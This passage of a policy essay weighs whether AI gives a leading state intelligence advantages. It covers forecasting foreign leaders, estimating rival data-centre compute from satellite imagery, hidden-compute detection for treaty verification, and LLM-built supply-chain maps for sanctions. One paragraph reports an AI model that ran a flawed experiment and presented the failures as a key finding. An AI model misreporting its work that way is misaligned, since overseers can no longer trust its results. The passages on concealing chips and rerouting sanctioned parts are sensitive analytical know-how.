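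### Can better forecasts add up to an advantage?

There is little evidence about how any one president behaves in the decisions that matter most. A president may have given thousands of speeches but faced only five serious crises. If he escalated in four of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for his tendency to escalate runs from about 28% to 99%. A model can also use evidence from other leaders, but its prediction then partly reflects what a typical leader would do.

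A president who knows that a rival is modelling him can also change his behaviour. The CIA wanted the public to know about its chatbot, according to Nover in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, so foreign governments know about it too. They could ask a commercial model to simulate their own president and see which moves it rated unlikely. But the least expected move is often a bad one, and a president cannot easily change his country's interests just to be unpredictable. He can more easily plant misleading statements in his speeches, especially if he knows that software is scoring them.

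Advisers may also trust a simulation because it is fluent. A virtual president who explains his reasons in a familiar voice can be more persuasive than a bare estimate of "20%", even if the reasons are invented. Running the simulation ten times doesn't help much, because all ten answers come from the same model and share its mistakes. An agency could guard against this by recording the simulation's forecasts and scoring them against what happens. MITRE found that many people in American intelligence resisted that kind of measurement even for human analysts.

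Researchers also have to test forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that several papers claiming AI beats superforecasters tested it on past events. A model may have learned the outcome in training or find it in a search, and a model simulating a president would have the same unfair advantage if researchers tested it on past crises.

The best reply to these objections is that modest gains can add up over many decisions. Suppose a government makes 1,000 smaller choices a year that depend on how foreign officials will react, such as when to offer a trade concession or whether to send a ship. If each success is worth $5 million and better forecasts raise the success rate from 60% to 63%, the government gains 30 successes, or $150 million, a year. It can also track how these choices turn out and improve, because they are frequent and the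 results come quickly.

More accurate predictions of foreign leaders' decisions could make the leading state a better negotiator over many years. A disarming strike leaves much less room for error, because it depends on a few predictions that all have to be right the first time. The attacker would have to know whether the rival's president would fire his surviving missiles within half an hour, and no nuclear power has ever faced that choice.

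## Watching a rival's AI program from outside

Training an advanced AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that hold them are much easier to observe than a president's intentions. The leading state has good reason to watch those buildings, because it needs to know how large its lead is and whether its rival is catching up. Premise 1, that a rival's activity leaves traces, is very strong for AI hardware but weaker for what the rival does with it.

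### What a large data centre cannot hide

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group tracks AI data centres worldwide. Its analysts look for three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the building, rows of diesel generators beside it for backup power, and a substation that connects it to the grid. In China a building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of it are still visible. Free satellite pictures also show when builders clear the land, often more than a year before the chips start running.

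Paperwork provides some of the details. American data centres normally need air-quality permits that state the number and capacity of their generators. Suppliers of specialised components also keep records, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using these to find undeclared sites. Some proposals for AI agreements also include monitoring where AI researchers work.

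Companies announce many sites themselves. In August 2026 the Chinese company Envision publicised the opening of a campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Other plans leak. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relied on unnamed sources for the type and number of chips, because pictures of a building site could not have shown either.

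### From cooling fans to chips

A data centre has to remove about as much heat as its equipment produces, so Epoch AI usually starts with the cooling. Its analysts measure and count the fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and adjust for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment. On one building at a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

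The number of chips follows from the IT power:

number of chips = IT power / (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of the machine that holds the chip, such as memory and fans. The IT overhead covers networking and other equipment outside that machine.

A site that needs 100 MW at full load could run about 49,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing, if it held no other AI chips. Epoch AI normally assumes that a site needs 1.4 times as much power as its IT equipment, which leaves 71 MW for that equipment. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the rating of a server with eight H100s as 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and similar equipment, which brings the figure to 1.45 kilowatts. With cooling included, each chip accounts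 for about 2 kilowatts of the site's power. If a company such as Google ran the site, Epoch AI would assume a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.4, which would raise the estimate to 57,000 chips.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100 MW site, that means 35,000 to 69,000 chips. The type of chip can matter even more. Nvidia's newer B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, and the same site full of B200s would have the computing power of about 88,000 H100s. With the mix of chips that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates for a Chinese campus, it would have the computing power of only about 34,000 H100s. A picture of the roof does not show which chips are inside, so analysts usually infer the type from who owns them and when the building opened.

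Analysts can also misread images. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. Comparing several independent sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

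### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Outsiders have used these methods on a rival state's data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, had built nearly identical three-storey buildings there in three zones. The northern zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so its buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

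The analysts then had to work out which buildings were running. Some satellite pictures showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that the blades were turning. A satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. Water vapour above a cooling tower and cars parked outside were also clues. Epoch AI used this evidence to date the campus's growth from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026.

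The 90% confidence interval for the later figure runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimate that the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Even at the top of its range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of their estimate for Colossus 2. The estimate is therefore good enough to show that Huawei's site is far behind, but too rough to show whether Huawei has met a target of 100,000.

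Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and most of its sites are American. Outside trackers can disagree even about American sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected an Amazon site in Indiana to be the first to reach 1 gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

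AI can now do some of this work. Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own tasks, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data centre. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. An earlier round of tests showed why a person still has to check the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment so badly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding. An AI analyst that made the same kind of mistake might report a gap in satellite coverage as a halt in construction.

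AI analysts may add little to monitoring the largest data centres, because there are few enough for a modest team to check by hand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cheap AI analysts would help much more with the longer list, but satellite images show the least about small sites.

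### Counting chips instead of buildings

Analysts can also follow the chips from the factory, since the Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. They think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster anyone could have built.

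Sales figures can put an upper limit on a country's computing power even when nobody knows where its chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, by the end of March 2026. Each does the work of about 0.76 H100s, so together they had about three-fifths of the computing power that Cottier and Bye estimate for Colossus 2 alone. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) calculate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. But China also has other chips, including Nvidia's, so Huawei's sales don't set an upper limit on the computing power Chinese companies can use.

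### Chips in one country, users in another

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in a data centre abroad and accessing them over the internet. A satellite image of the data centre would not show who its customers are. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. The rule is based on who uses the chips because their location no longer shows this.

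Rented computing seems to matter a great deal to some Chinese laboratories. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented chips. An analyst who counted only the data centres in China would have badly underestimated what Moonshot could do.

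ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Licensing could provide some of that information. It could also push Chinese companies into data centres in China, where American officials can photograph the buildings but have no power to demand customer records.

Even in the United States, it can be hard to tell from outside who is using a data center. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner of the site's chips and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as "speculative". AI companies often rent from cloud companies under secret agreements, so even a perfect estimate of a site's power may not reveal whose models it trains.

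### Secret data centres

Most research on hidden data centres comes from people who want countries to have a way to verify an agreement limiting AI. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, sites soon start to look like ordinary buildings.

| Number of H100s | Power | What a satellite could see |
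|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The 10 MW limit comes from a single test, in which software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. An intelligence agency may do better, but a state that hides its sites would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

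A state that put its chips underground would still have to release their heat. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that intelligence agencies can already detect underground construction. They also suggest using infrared to look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run continuously. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers using heat, sound and images to find data centres on the seabed, a possibility that nobody had seriously investigated before.

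Splitting the chips among many small sites may be a better way to hide them. Each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others, so the sites don't need very fast connections. Parshall studied sites as small as 16 H100s, because one draft treaty would leave clusters of that size unregistered. Each would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Electricity companies have found loads like that before. Parshall estimates that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power it sent down each line with the power its customers' meters recorded.

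A careful operator would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or office that already used much more electricity. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 H100s in this way. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations within two years would take about 130 of them. Horinger could do the same training in about 18 days if it ran at 40% of its peak speed. If inspectors visited 5,300 of the possible hosts at random over the two years, their chance of finding at least one secret site would be

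1 − (1 − 130/235,000)^5,300 ≈ 95%

Inspectors would have to make fewer than 3,000 visits a year, compared with about 30,000 by the American workplace safety agency. For a training run a tenth the size, the operator would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. Both estimates assume that inspectors always recognise the chips when they visit the right building.

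Even a 95% chance of being caught may not deter a government. Parshall takes a rule from inspection theory that cheating is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is less than gain/(gain + penalty). A government that valued a secret model at 30 times the penalty would accept any chance of being caught below about 97%.

These numbers apply to a country that lets inspectors in and gives them honest data from its electricity grid. An intelligence agency watching an uncooperative rival would have no inspectors there and could get the grid data only by hacking, so it would have to rely more on people. Parshall expects each small site to need a visit from a technician about once a year, and electricians and internet providers might also notice something odd. Spreading the chips over more sites makes them harder to see from above but gives the agency more people to recruit.

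### What only an insider knows

Analysts can learn very little about algorithms from even the best-observed data centre. Parshall calculates that algorithms currently become about three times as efficient each year. A secret one-year lead in methods would therefore let a laboratory at Horinger cut Colossus 2's fourteenfold advantage to less than fivefold without adding any cooling towers. Power use varies in one pattern when chips are training a model and in another when they are answering users' questions. But an analyst needs detailed meter readings to tell the two apart, and those readings don't show how good the model is.

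Outsiders can measure a model's quality once they can use it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that when DeepSeek released V4, the company said the model was three to six months behind the leading ones. Anyone could test that claim. If a laboratory kept its best model for its own researchers or its country's army, outsiders could not test it. A rival would need a spy, a leak or access to the laboratory's network to learn about it.

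Insiders can reveal a great deal about an AI program. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure, its training methods and how well Huawei's systems worked. The publication checked his technical claims against public documents and supply-chain data. Any insider's claims should be checked this way, since a founder, for example, may want to impress his audience. Insiders can also expose American companies' work to China. In January 2026, the US Department of Justice announced that a jury had convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software to benefit China.

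A thief may also take the model itself. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte and could be copied over a 100-megabit connection in about 22 hours. With the weights, a rival could test what the model can do instead of guessing from the size of a building. If the model recognised targets for an army, those tests could show which camouflage fooled it. The weights would not include the training data or the failed experiments, though, and what the rival learned would lose value when the laboratory trained a successor.

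### Can the laggard see the leader?

If the United States leads and China lags, China can probably see American data centres at least as well as the United States can see Chinese ones. Many American permits are online, and Elon Musk has posted about his own data centres. Private firms sell much of the remaining information. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* told clients that thermal images from a drone showed two units running at Stargate's site in Abilene. The firm's *Vulcan Holiday Update* says it monitors more than 95% of the data-centre capacity listed in one industry database. A foreign government could learn much of this through an ordinary subscription.

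The leading state's AI laboratories know far more than any outsider about their unreleased models, their algorithms and how they divide their chips between projects. Their government may not know all of this. Until it passes laws that require companies to report such information, a foreign state with a good spy in one laboratory could know more about that laboratory's next model than the government does.

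Without such a spy, the laggard would see the leader's data centres growing but would have to guess what the models in them could do. It might then assume the worst, and fear of falling hopelessly behind could give it a motive to attack.

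## Mapping a rival's economy for sanctions

Analysts can use the trade records that help them follow AI chips to learn what else a rival's economy depends on. Economic transparency means knowing which firms, parts and payments an economy cannot replace. A state with this knowledge could aim sanctions at those firms, parts and payments, and might coerce a rival without finding its missiles. That would be an easier way to satisfy premise 5, that the leader can use its knowledge to disarm or coerce the rival before the rival reacts.

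### Watching a hub or closing it

Much of the world's finance and communication passes through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. Hubs grow because new users prefer the network that most others already use, and it is hard to leave unless the others leave too. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe two ways a state can use its authority over a hub. The state can read what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. It can also shut a rival out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

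To watch a rival through a network hub or cut it off, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and institutions that can give the hub's owners orders. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States and its allies could both watch SWIFT and cut others off from it, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information without asking its allies, but it had no institutions for cutting another state off. Cutting a bank off from SWIFT also reduces what a state can learn by watching, because the bank no longer sends messages there. The British faced a similar choice between acting on Ultra intelligence and protecting its source.

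Other scholars, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected dependence to become more equal as networks grew. Farrell and Newman reply that the main networks have become more centralised, but accept that their argument does not cover commodities that many suppliers sell without a shared network. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the state's gain as a bargaining advantage, which is much less than the ability to impose its will.

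### Building the map

Most trade between firms does not pass through a hub that one state controls, and no public register lists it. Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing supply networks*, estimate that the main datasets together cover fewer than 3 million of the world's roughly 300 million firms. Analysts have to piece together the rest from partial records. Customs records show who shipped what to whom, ship-tracking beacons can show whether the cargo reached its declared destination, and invoices show who paid. For example, a trading company might register in March and import 20,000 navigation chips by June, in a country with no factory that uses them. Each record looks ordinary alone, but together they suggest that the chips are being sent on to another country.

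Software first has to work out which records concern the same firm. In *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs*, Fukada and Mizuno (2026) removed endings such as "Inc.", looked names up in a table of Chinese and English aliases, and compared the spelling of the rest. They used this method to map suppliers in China, where listed companies typically disclose only their largest suppliers and customers. Their system searched for 130,685 firms and gave a language model only the short summaries that appear with search results. For listed firms, it found 9.3 times as many relationships as a database of official disclosures. In a sample of 100 firms, the model found about 20 times as many relationships when it read whole pages instead of summaries, but it had to process 250 times as much text. An intelligence agency could have a model read whole pages for the few hundred firms it cared about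 most.

Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, used a language model to map the semiconductor industry from 170 million pages on companies' own websites. In a check against human readers, 88% of the pages that the model marked as describing a business relationship did so, and it found 70% of all such pages. A commercial database lacked about 78% of the supply links in the finished map. But among the firms that both covered, the map contained only 380 of the database's 3,031 links.

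Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many links both sources missed. The map had 1,692 links among the same firms. If the two sources missed links independently, the true total would be about 1,692 × 3,031 / 380, or 13,500, and the two sources together would have found about a third of them. The total could be higher, because well-known links tend to appear in both sources, or lower, because some of the recorded links are wrong.

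Other questions can't be answered from any single document. *Helicase* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that maps a network of suppliers, marks the parts it is least sure of, and searches again there. On the hardest 20 of 80 test questions, which required piecing together obscure suppliers, the system scored 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false links and missed ones. Two simpler search agents scored 0.32 and 0.39. At $0.20 to $0.45 a question, 100,000 questions would cost at most $45,000. But the test questions were about products such as shampoo and french fries, whose makers have less reason to hide their suppliers than a missile factory does. The system's average confidence also differed from its accuracy by 25 percentage points.

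### Predicting links nobody disclosed

Software can also estimate which firms probably trade with each other when neither has disclosed it. A model learns from known links, using the firms' products, size, location and existing partners, and then scores every other pair. For carmakers' suppliers, one model that Mungo and colleagues reviewed had an AUROC of about 0.95, meaning it ranked a real link above a randomly chosen unlinked pair about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on some countries and tested on another still scored above 0.75. They did much worse when trained on a commercial database of mostly large firms and tested on Ecuador's tax records.

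Even a model that scores 0.95 can predict mostly false links, for the same reason that a good launcher detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 firms have 5,000 supply links among 999,000 possible ones. A model with that score might find 88% of the links (4,400) and wrongly flag 12% of the other pairs (about 119,000). Fewer than 4% of the pairs it flagged would then be real links. A government could use such a list to decide whom to investigate, but the list would be too inaccurate for deciding whom to sanction.

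Intercepted communications could greatly improve the odds of identifying supply links between firms. In one European country, researchers compared phone records with a survey of firms and found that two firms that talked for more than 30 seconds a day on average were about 90% likely to have a supply link. *Revealing production networks from firm growth dynamics* (2023) found that the sales of linked firms also tend to grow and shrink together, which gives analysts another clue.

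New companies are the hardest to map. *InterCorpRel-LLM* (2025) reports that standard network models did worst on pairs in which both firms were missing from the training data, as a shell company set up last month would be. Adding a language model that could use text about the firms helped considerably, but smugglers can write that text themselves.

### Why the critical firm may be small

Suppose a rival builds 1,000 missiles a year, and each needs a $200,000 guidance unit. Five suppliers, A to E, make the units. If any one of them closes, the other four can raise their output by 20%. All five buy the same $500 crystal from a sixth firm, F.

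| Firm that closes | Its yearly sales | Missile output lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | $80 million | 28% |
| B | $50 million | 10% |
| C | $30 million | None |
| D or E | $20 million each | None |
| F | $0.5 million | 100%, once stocks of crystals run out |

F has less than a hundredth of A's sales, and a list of the missile factory's suppliers would not include F because it doesn't sell to the factory.

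*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in a whole economy. The researchers used tax records to reconstruct the trade among 91,595 Hungarian firms in 2017, then simulated the failure of each one. The failure of any one of 32 firms, or 0.035% of the total, put about 23% of the network's output at risk. The largest of the 32 were thousands of times the size of the smallest. About a third were small companies that mattered only because they supplied a critical firm.

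Closing all 32 would do less than 32 times the damage of closing one, because most of them depend on one another and each failure stops largely the same production. A state imposing sanctions could therefore choose whichever was easiest to reach, and would gain little from hitting a second.

The 23% figure assumes that nobody replaces what the failed firm made. It also depends on which inputs firms can't do without. When the researchers treated every input as essential, 66 firms each threatened about 42% of output, and when they treated none as essential, the group of very risky firms disappeared. The simulation also left out foreign trade, which sanctions usually target. Of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016, 12 had left the group by 2017, so a year-old target list would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

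### Foreign parts in Russian missiles

Ukraine and its allies have spent years mapping the supply chain of Russia's arms industry. Ukrainian military intelligence publishes a catalogue of foreign parts from Russian weapons, including the Kh-101 missile (War & Sanctions, *Kh-101 Missile*). In August 2026 Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, showed reporters parts from Iskander ballistic missiles and other weapons. *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that investigators had traced guidance and navigation parts to the United States, Japan, Germany, Taiwan, France, Britain and Switzerland. Components from Nvidia and Texas Instruments, among other Western companies, still reach Russia.

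The parts travel through other countries. The main gap, according to Doluda (2026) in *US chips outnumber China's in Russian missiles, Ukraine says*, is that customs rules do not control what happens to goods after they reach places such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan. In October the European Union responded with its largest sanctions list yet, covering 1,569 Russian arms suppliers and their bosses. Most of the firms help supply the makers of ballistic missiles, according to Zoria (2026) in *EU blacklists 1,569 Russian arms suppliers and their bosses*.

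Russia has adapted to sanctions about as fast as governments have imposed them. By August 2026, governments had imposed nearly 24,000 sanctions on people and organisations linked to Russia since 2022, yet military officials said Russia was raising its output of ballistic and high-speed missiles to more than 100 a month. Livingstone reports that Russian missile makers can replace middlemen almost as quickly as governments sanction them. A Ukrainian investigation in 2024 found that about 70% of the foreign parts in Russian missiles came from American companies, and Vlasiuk said in 2026 that the United States was still the leading source. Russia might have built more missiles without the sanctions, but nobody knows how many more.

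Smugglers can replace a middleman faster than investigators can have one sanctioned. If investigators need 26 weeks to trace a middleman and have it sanctioned, and the buyer needs two weeks to set up another, the route is open 93% of the time. If AI cut the 26 weeks to four, the route would still be open two-thirds of the time. The buyer can also prepare the next company in advance and use AI to write its website, contracts and invoices. The quantities are also small. If each missile needs 50 imported chips, 100 missiles a month need 5,000, which would fit in a suitcase.

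### What China can learn from rare-earth licences

China controls a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, metals used to make strong magnets for motors and weapons. Chinese law requires exporters of controlled goods to submit documents showing who will use them and for what. After enough applications, officials could work out which foreign factories need which magnets, and perhaps how many weapons those factories are making. Licensing thus gives China a panopticon as well as a chokepoint. Buyers cannot easily withhold the information, because without a licence they get no magnets.

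In June 2026 China restricted exports to ten American organisations, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies central to American efforts to develop a domestic rare-earth supply. Shanghai Metals Market, in *China Hits Back*, calls the move largely symbolic for Chinese magnet exports but expects higher costs and delays for American projects. A month later China barred exports of goods with military uses to 14 European organisations and forbade foreign companies from passing such goods on to them. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) describes the targets as carefully chosen points in Europe's supply chains, among them the arms maker Rheinmetall and a Polish maker of infrared detectors. Chinese officials could have chosen these targets from public information, so the list doesn't prove that they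 used licence applications to find weak points.

China also has trouble with rerouting. Since July 2026 its commerce ministry has offered rewards for tips about illegal mineral exports, including shipments through third countries, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026). Xu's *China’s new front in rare earth export violations* (2026) reports that the announcement followed the arrest of two Japanese nationals over alleged smuggling. The ministry would have less need to pay informers if licence documents reliably showed where the minerals ended up.

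### From economic damage to political concessions

The damage from a well-aimed sanction depends on how long the target takes to find a substitute. An economy whose output fell by 23% would lose about 2% of its yearly output if the drop lasted one month, and 11.5% if it lasted six. Industries can rebuild their networks within a few years. In the map by Köse and colleagues, links between semiconductor firms fell from 3,373 in 2019 to 2,996 in 2022, after the pandemic and the chip shortage, and recovered to 3,340 by 2024. Those firms could trade much more freely than a sanctioned country can, and the AI boom probably created some of the new links.

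A rival can also find its weak points before the leader does, because its tax office already has the invoices that a foreign agency would have to steal. Diem and colleagues suggest that governments use such records to identify critical firms and make sure they have a second supplier or larger stocks. In the missile example, a year's supply of crystals would cost the rival only $500,000.

Sanctions also hurt the side that imposes them. The EU restricted 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong on 23 July 2026, as part of a package against Russia, and China announced measures against 14 European organisations the next day. Fear of such harm probably helps explain why governments leave some obvious targets alone. In late November Ukraine's sanctions envoy was still asking the EU to act against two targets that nobody needed AI to find: Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, and sales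 of alumina, the raw material for aluminium, according to Euronews' *Ukraine's sanctions envoy urges EU to target Rosatom and alumina sales* (2026).

Even severe economic damage may not make a government concede, because the government weighs the damage against what it would have to give up. In 2018 the United States used its position in world finance to penalise foreign companies that traded with Iran. Eight years later Iran was fighting a war with the United States and still had not accepted American terms. Sanctions may be better at delaying a particular weapon than at changing a government's mind, but a determined government can limit the delay too. If chips run short, it can supply missile factories first and leave makers of cars and washing machines without them.

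## Open and closed societies as intelligence targets

What a rival publishes partly determines how much of its economy an analyst can map. Democracies publish far more than one-party states do, and software can now read nearly all of it. This difference in openness could make an AI lead less one-sided, because a closed state that trails in AI could learn a great deal about an open leader from published material alone. It also affects premise 2, that the leader can collect a rival's traces, and premise 4, that the rival cannot restore concealment fast enough.

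### What a democracy gives away

The United States publishes even its intelligence spending totals. For fiscal 2025 they were about $73.3 billion for national intelligence and $27.8 billion for military intelligence, according to Defense-Aerospace's *China's New Missiles, Drones and Carrier Aircraft Test U.S. Intelligence Capacity*. It publishes ordinary military spending in much more detail. Suppose a budget funds a hangar at a certain air base. A contract notice gives its floor area, court papers from a dispute with the builder describe its doors, a local newspaper reports the delay, and commercial satellite images show the roof going on. A foreign analyst who combines these can work out which aircraft will fit inside and roughly when they will arrive.

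Data brokers, which resell personal information, also make individuals easy to study. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought records on American service members for as little as 12 cents each. At that price, records on all of the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty would cost about $156,000. Foreign recruiters could use these records to decide whom to approach. Chinese intelligence already looks online for sources among government employees, soldiers and academics, according to FDD's *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence* (2025), and commercial AI tools can speed up that work.

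The volume of published material used to give some protection, but language models take much of it away. TRS, a Chinese company that supplies the military, claims to have collected more than 500 billion items from 196 countries and regions. A human analyst who read one item a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than four million years to finish.

### How China's military reads open sources

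The fullest public account of this work comes from Recorded Future, an American security company. *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023) described a growing network of companies, institutes and universities that helped the People's Liberation Army (PLA) exploit open sources. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) examined what generative AI had added. One military institute had applied for a patent on a model that turns English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. A state arms company's research institute had patented a more ambitious system, which would train a model on open sources, agents' reports, intercepts, maps and technical data, then use it at every stage of intelligence work.

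Patents show what engineers hope to build, which may differ from what officers use. Procurement records are better evidence, but fewer are relevant. Among hundreds of likely references to generative AI, Haver found only three likely cases of the military or arms industry buying or trying to buy it for intelligence. One was a system to detect early signs of infectious disease. TRS earned only about $3.4 million from open-source intelligence in 2024, though it reported 90 new defence customers.

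Later reports point to wider use of AI in the Chinese military. Procurement notices mentioning DeepSeek became more frequent throughout 2025, according to BusinessWorld. A Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), describes a systematic effort to use AI for military advantage. Neither report measures the accuracy of the resulting intelligence.

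The clearest evidence of harm concerns satellite images. On 17 July 2026 an Iranian missile attack killed three American troops at a base in Jordan. *U.S. Links Chinese Satellite Imagery to Iranian Strike That Killed Three Troops* (Bergengruen, Holliday and Seth, 2026) cites American officials who said Iran had obtained detailed images of the base from Chinese entities before and after the attack. The officials did not accuse Beijing of direct involvement, and China demanded proof. In December CNBC reported that a Chinese company had built a satellite, later sold to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, whose AI was trained on Nvidia chips to spot military targets (Political Wire, *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases*, 2026).

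A lead in AI gives an open society little protection against this kind of reading, because a rival with weaker models can still do it well enough. For example, PLA researchers built one of their open-source intelligence models from Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download.

### How China closes its sources

Chinese officials restrict public information because documents that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined, which is also why foreign analysts collect them. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) reports that in 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to prevent leaks "caused by data aggregation". American research may have hastened the restrictions. Researchers at Georgetown University recalled in *Time* that think tanks had used Chinese records to show, for example, how the PLA hoped to get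 American-designed chips.

In March 2023 China's internet regulator told data companies to restrict foreign access to sensitive information such as patents and statistics, BNN Bloomberg reported. On 1 April CNKI, a portal estimated to hold more than 90% of the scholarly work published in China, closed some of its databases to foreign users. Those users lost access to theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and the census, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023).

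The government was also publishing less. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024) found that the State Council released 88% of its policy documents in 2015 but only 68% in 2022. The table lists some other restrictions.

| Date | Restriction | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Courts cut the number of judgments they put online by 63% | Brussee and von Carnap |
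| From 2022 | Wind, China's main financial data company, cut foreign access | Brussee and von Carnap |
| October 2022 | Anhui province began consistently blocking foreign visitors to its website | Brussee |
| August 2023 | The statistics bureau suspended youth unemployment figures after a record high | Brussee and von Carnap |
| September 2023 | The Supreme People's Court closed its Chinese-language site to visitors from outside the mainland | Brussee |

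Collecting information in person became riskier too. In 2023 China expanded its anti-espionage law and cracked down on foreign auditors and firms that investigate business partners, according to Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023). That April, Bain, an American consultancy, said police had questioned staff at its Shanghai office (Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules*, 2023).

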